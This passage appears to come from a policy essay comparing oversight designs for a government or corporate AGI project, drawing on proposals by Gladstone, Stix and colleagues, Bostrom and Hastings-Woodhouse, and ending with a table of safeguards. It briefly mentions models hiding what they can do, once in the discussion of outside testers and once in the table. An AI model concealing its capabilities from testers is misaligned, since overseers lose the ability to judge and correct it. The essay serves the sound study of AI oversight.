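Gladstone insists that the project answer to elected representatives but otherwise leaves open who should oversee it. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists it consulted doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day. Under its plan, companies would probably do much of the building while a department, most likely Energy, supervised their security, their control of the AI and the chain of command. This would separate the builders from their supervisors better than a project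 run entirely by officials. But the department would still want its project to succeed, a conflict of interest similar to that of the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those jobs in 1974.

Another of Gladstone's proposals would weaken oversight by giving the project money that does not expire at the end of the year. This is meant to protect the project from budget delays, and Gladstone acknowledges that Congress would give up some control. In the invented case, the annual vote gives managers a reason to hide the bad result, but it also lets legislators demand answers and withhold funding until they get them.

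### Outside scientists and the public

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, address a similar problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They focus on companies that use their best models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. They don't cover government projects, but expect many of the same concerns to apply there. In their design, an internal team tests a model before other staff may use it, and an independent board decides whether to allow that use.

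They would also let outside scientists, bound by confidentiality agreements, test the model on the company's premises, read its written reasoning and adjust its training to see what it was hiding. Outsiders would get better evidence this way than under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, unless they joined her board or one of her teams. But a scientist who found something alarming could not publish it or ask other scientists to check it.

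Stix and colleagues propose telling cleared staff and selected government agencies about test results, safety measures and rules on who may use a model. Informing an agency puts an outside check on a company, but in a government project, one part of the executive branch would be informing another. For an equivalent check, the project would have to inform Congress, a court or some other body that the president does not control.

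They would tell the public very little about the models, partly to avoid encouraging a race. People might learn that a board existed, who sat on it and how it worked, but not whether it had overruled the engineers. Kokotajlo would instead publish safety cases and test scores.

Gladstone is less clear about how much the public should be told. It says the United States should commit to as much transparency and oversight as it can, because allies would trust an accountable American project more than a Chinese one. But it also wants major decisions kept within a small group, and counts freedom-of-information requests among the leaks that a remote data centre could help prevent. A project that resisted those requests would struggle to persuade allies that its oversight was real.

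### A company instead of a government project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies, rather than a government, build AGI. Investors around the world could buy shares. The host government would set safety rules and could stop a dangerous model, but legal protections would make it difficult for the government to seize the company. Bostrom thinks dividing power this way would reduce the risk that one small group controls AGI.

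In the invented example, the company and the government could each expose misreporting by the other. Bostrom suggests that officials could work inside the company, as they already do at weapons factories, or that a government board could monitor it continuously. An official there could report the 7 trials if managers hid them, and the company would have lawyers and could speak publicly if the government misrepresented its work. Stock-exchange rules would also require regular disclosures to investors, although it is unclear whether those rules would cover a test result on an unreleased model.

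This protection has large gaps. Bostrom notes that disclosure might reveal secrets to competitors, so regulators could grant exemptions, or the company could list its shares in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, where it would have to disclose less. He also wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they oppose a government takeover. A senator with a large stake would then have a financial reason not to ask about a bad test result.

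Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If the government favoured a single company and held back its rivals, it would remove the competitors that Forethought values as a check on power. With several companies, engineers at one might recognise a false claim made by another, but the companies would be under more pressure to release models quickly.

### Delay, leaks and scarce experts

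All of these checks take time, and someone who thinks China is a few months behind will resent the delay. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts it. She doubts that anyone will be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model by the time one can be trained, so she expects the project would have to pause.

She would also have a separate body assess how close the race is, because the teams building AGI could gain money and freedom by exaggerating Chinese progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had been a major reason for taking risks with the atomic bomb.

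Gladstone gives more weight to speed. It would let a few people make narrowly defined urgent decisions, as some military commanders can under nuclear plans. Larger decisions would go to someone who answers to voters. Bostrom expects normal rule-making to be too slow and would rely more on close contact between officials and executives. That could save weeks, but an auditor would have little to examine when decisions are made in private meetings.

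A spy or an angry employee could also abuse the power to halt training. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. A weaker alternative would only let staff request a pause, and the audit or risk team would have to answer quickly. The better choice depends on how fast a model could become dangerous, which she admits experts disagree about.

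More overseers also mean more possible leaks. At the 1% chance per person used earlier, adding 30 auditors and risk analysts to a group of 40 would raise the chance of disclosure from about 33% to about 50%. A security officer would see that as a drawback. The public could benefit if a leak revealed that the project had misled Congress, but not if it revealed how to steal the model. Hastings-Woodhouse would remove sensitive details from public reports, and Stix and colleagues would limit who receives them. Neither measure helps much if the people making those decisions have something to hide.

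The board could also lose its independence. Senate confirmation, the limit on party members, and restricting the board to technical safety would help, but members also need protection from dismissal. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose appointment rules Hastings-Woodhouse also uses as a model. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. Companies have similar difficulties. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

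Finding qualified members would be hard even for a president who wanted an honest board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants members who understand catastrophic risks from AI, but cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about those risks. Familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how experts perceived the danger. A president could therefore bias the board in either direction while appointing only accomplished scientists.

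She suggests recruiting from outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, from the government's own testers and from other dangerous industries. Each recruit would leave one fewer outside expert to question the project. Official security clearances would slow recruitment further. Gladstone thinks good private background checks could be faster and more thorough, but the law would still have to let people who passed them see classified results.

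### What each safeguard would catch

The costs below are rough judgements, since nobody has used these safeguards in an AGI project. The notice to congressional leaders is the addition suggested above.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports at fixed intervals | Slow trends, or a team that stops reporting | Sudden changes between reports | Low if only the three recipients read them |
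| Reports after growth in computing | Abilities that appear as training grows | Abilities that new tools unlock | Low, but they reveal the pace of training |
| Reports on listed capabilities | Dangers that somebody foresaw | Unlisted dangers, or a model that hides its ability | Moderate, because they show exactly what the model can do |
| Emergency channel | Managers who soften or delay a warning | Testers who stay silent, or leaders who ignore them | Moderate, because more people see the first version |
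| Dissent channel with a surrogate | Disputes over unsafe work | Complaints about the auditors on the panel | Low |
| Staff power to halt training | Danger that one person notices early | Danger that nobody notices | Almost none |
| Board with legal authority | Weak safety cases | Evidence that never reaches it | Low, because few people need full access |
| Audit team or special inspector general | Broken rules and repairs that only appear to work | Faults that the auditors cannot recognise | Moderate, because they need wide access |
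| Separate risk team | Optimism among people who want to continue | Dangers that nobody can yet measure | Moderate |
| Regular talks with researchers | Filtered reports | Problems that the researchers have not found | Moderate, because overseers may learn the methods too |
| Outside specialists testing on site | Blind spots that the staff share | Problems outside the agreed tests | Moderate, with confidentiality agreements |
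| Audits for Congress by GAO | False or incomplete briefings | Technical faults, and events that move faster than an audit | Moderate, because another body holds the secrets |
| Same-day notice to congressional leaders | A vote based on out-of-date information | Anything the project itself has missed | Low, with eight more people informed |
| Stock-exchange disclosure | Some risks that matter to investors | Test results that a company may keep private | High, because rivals can read it |
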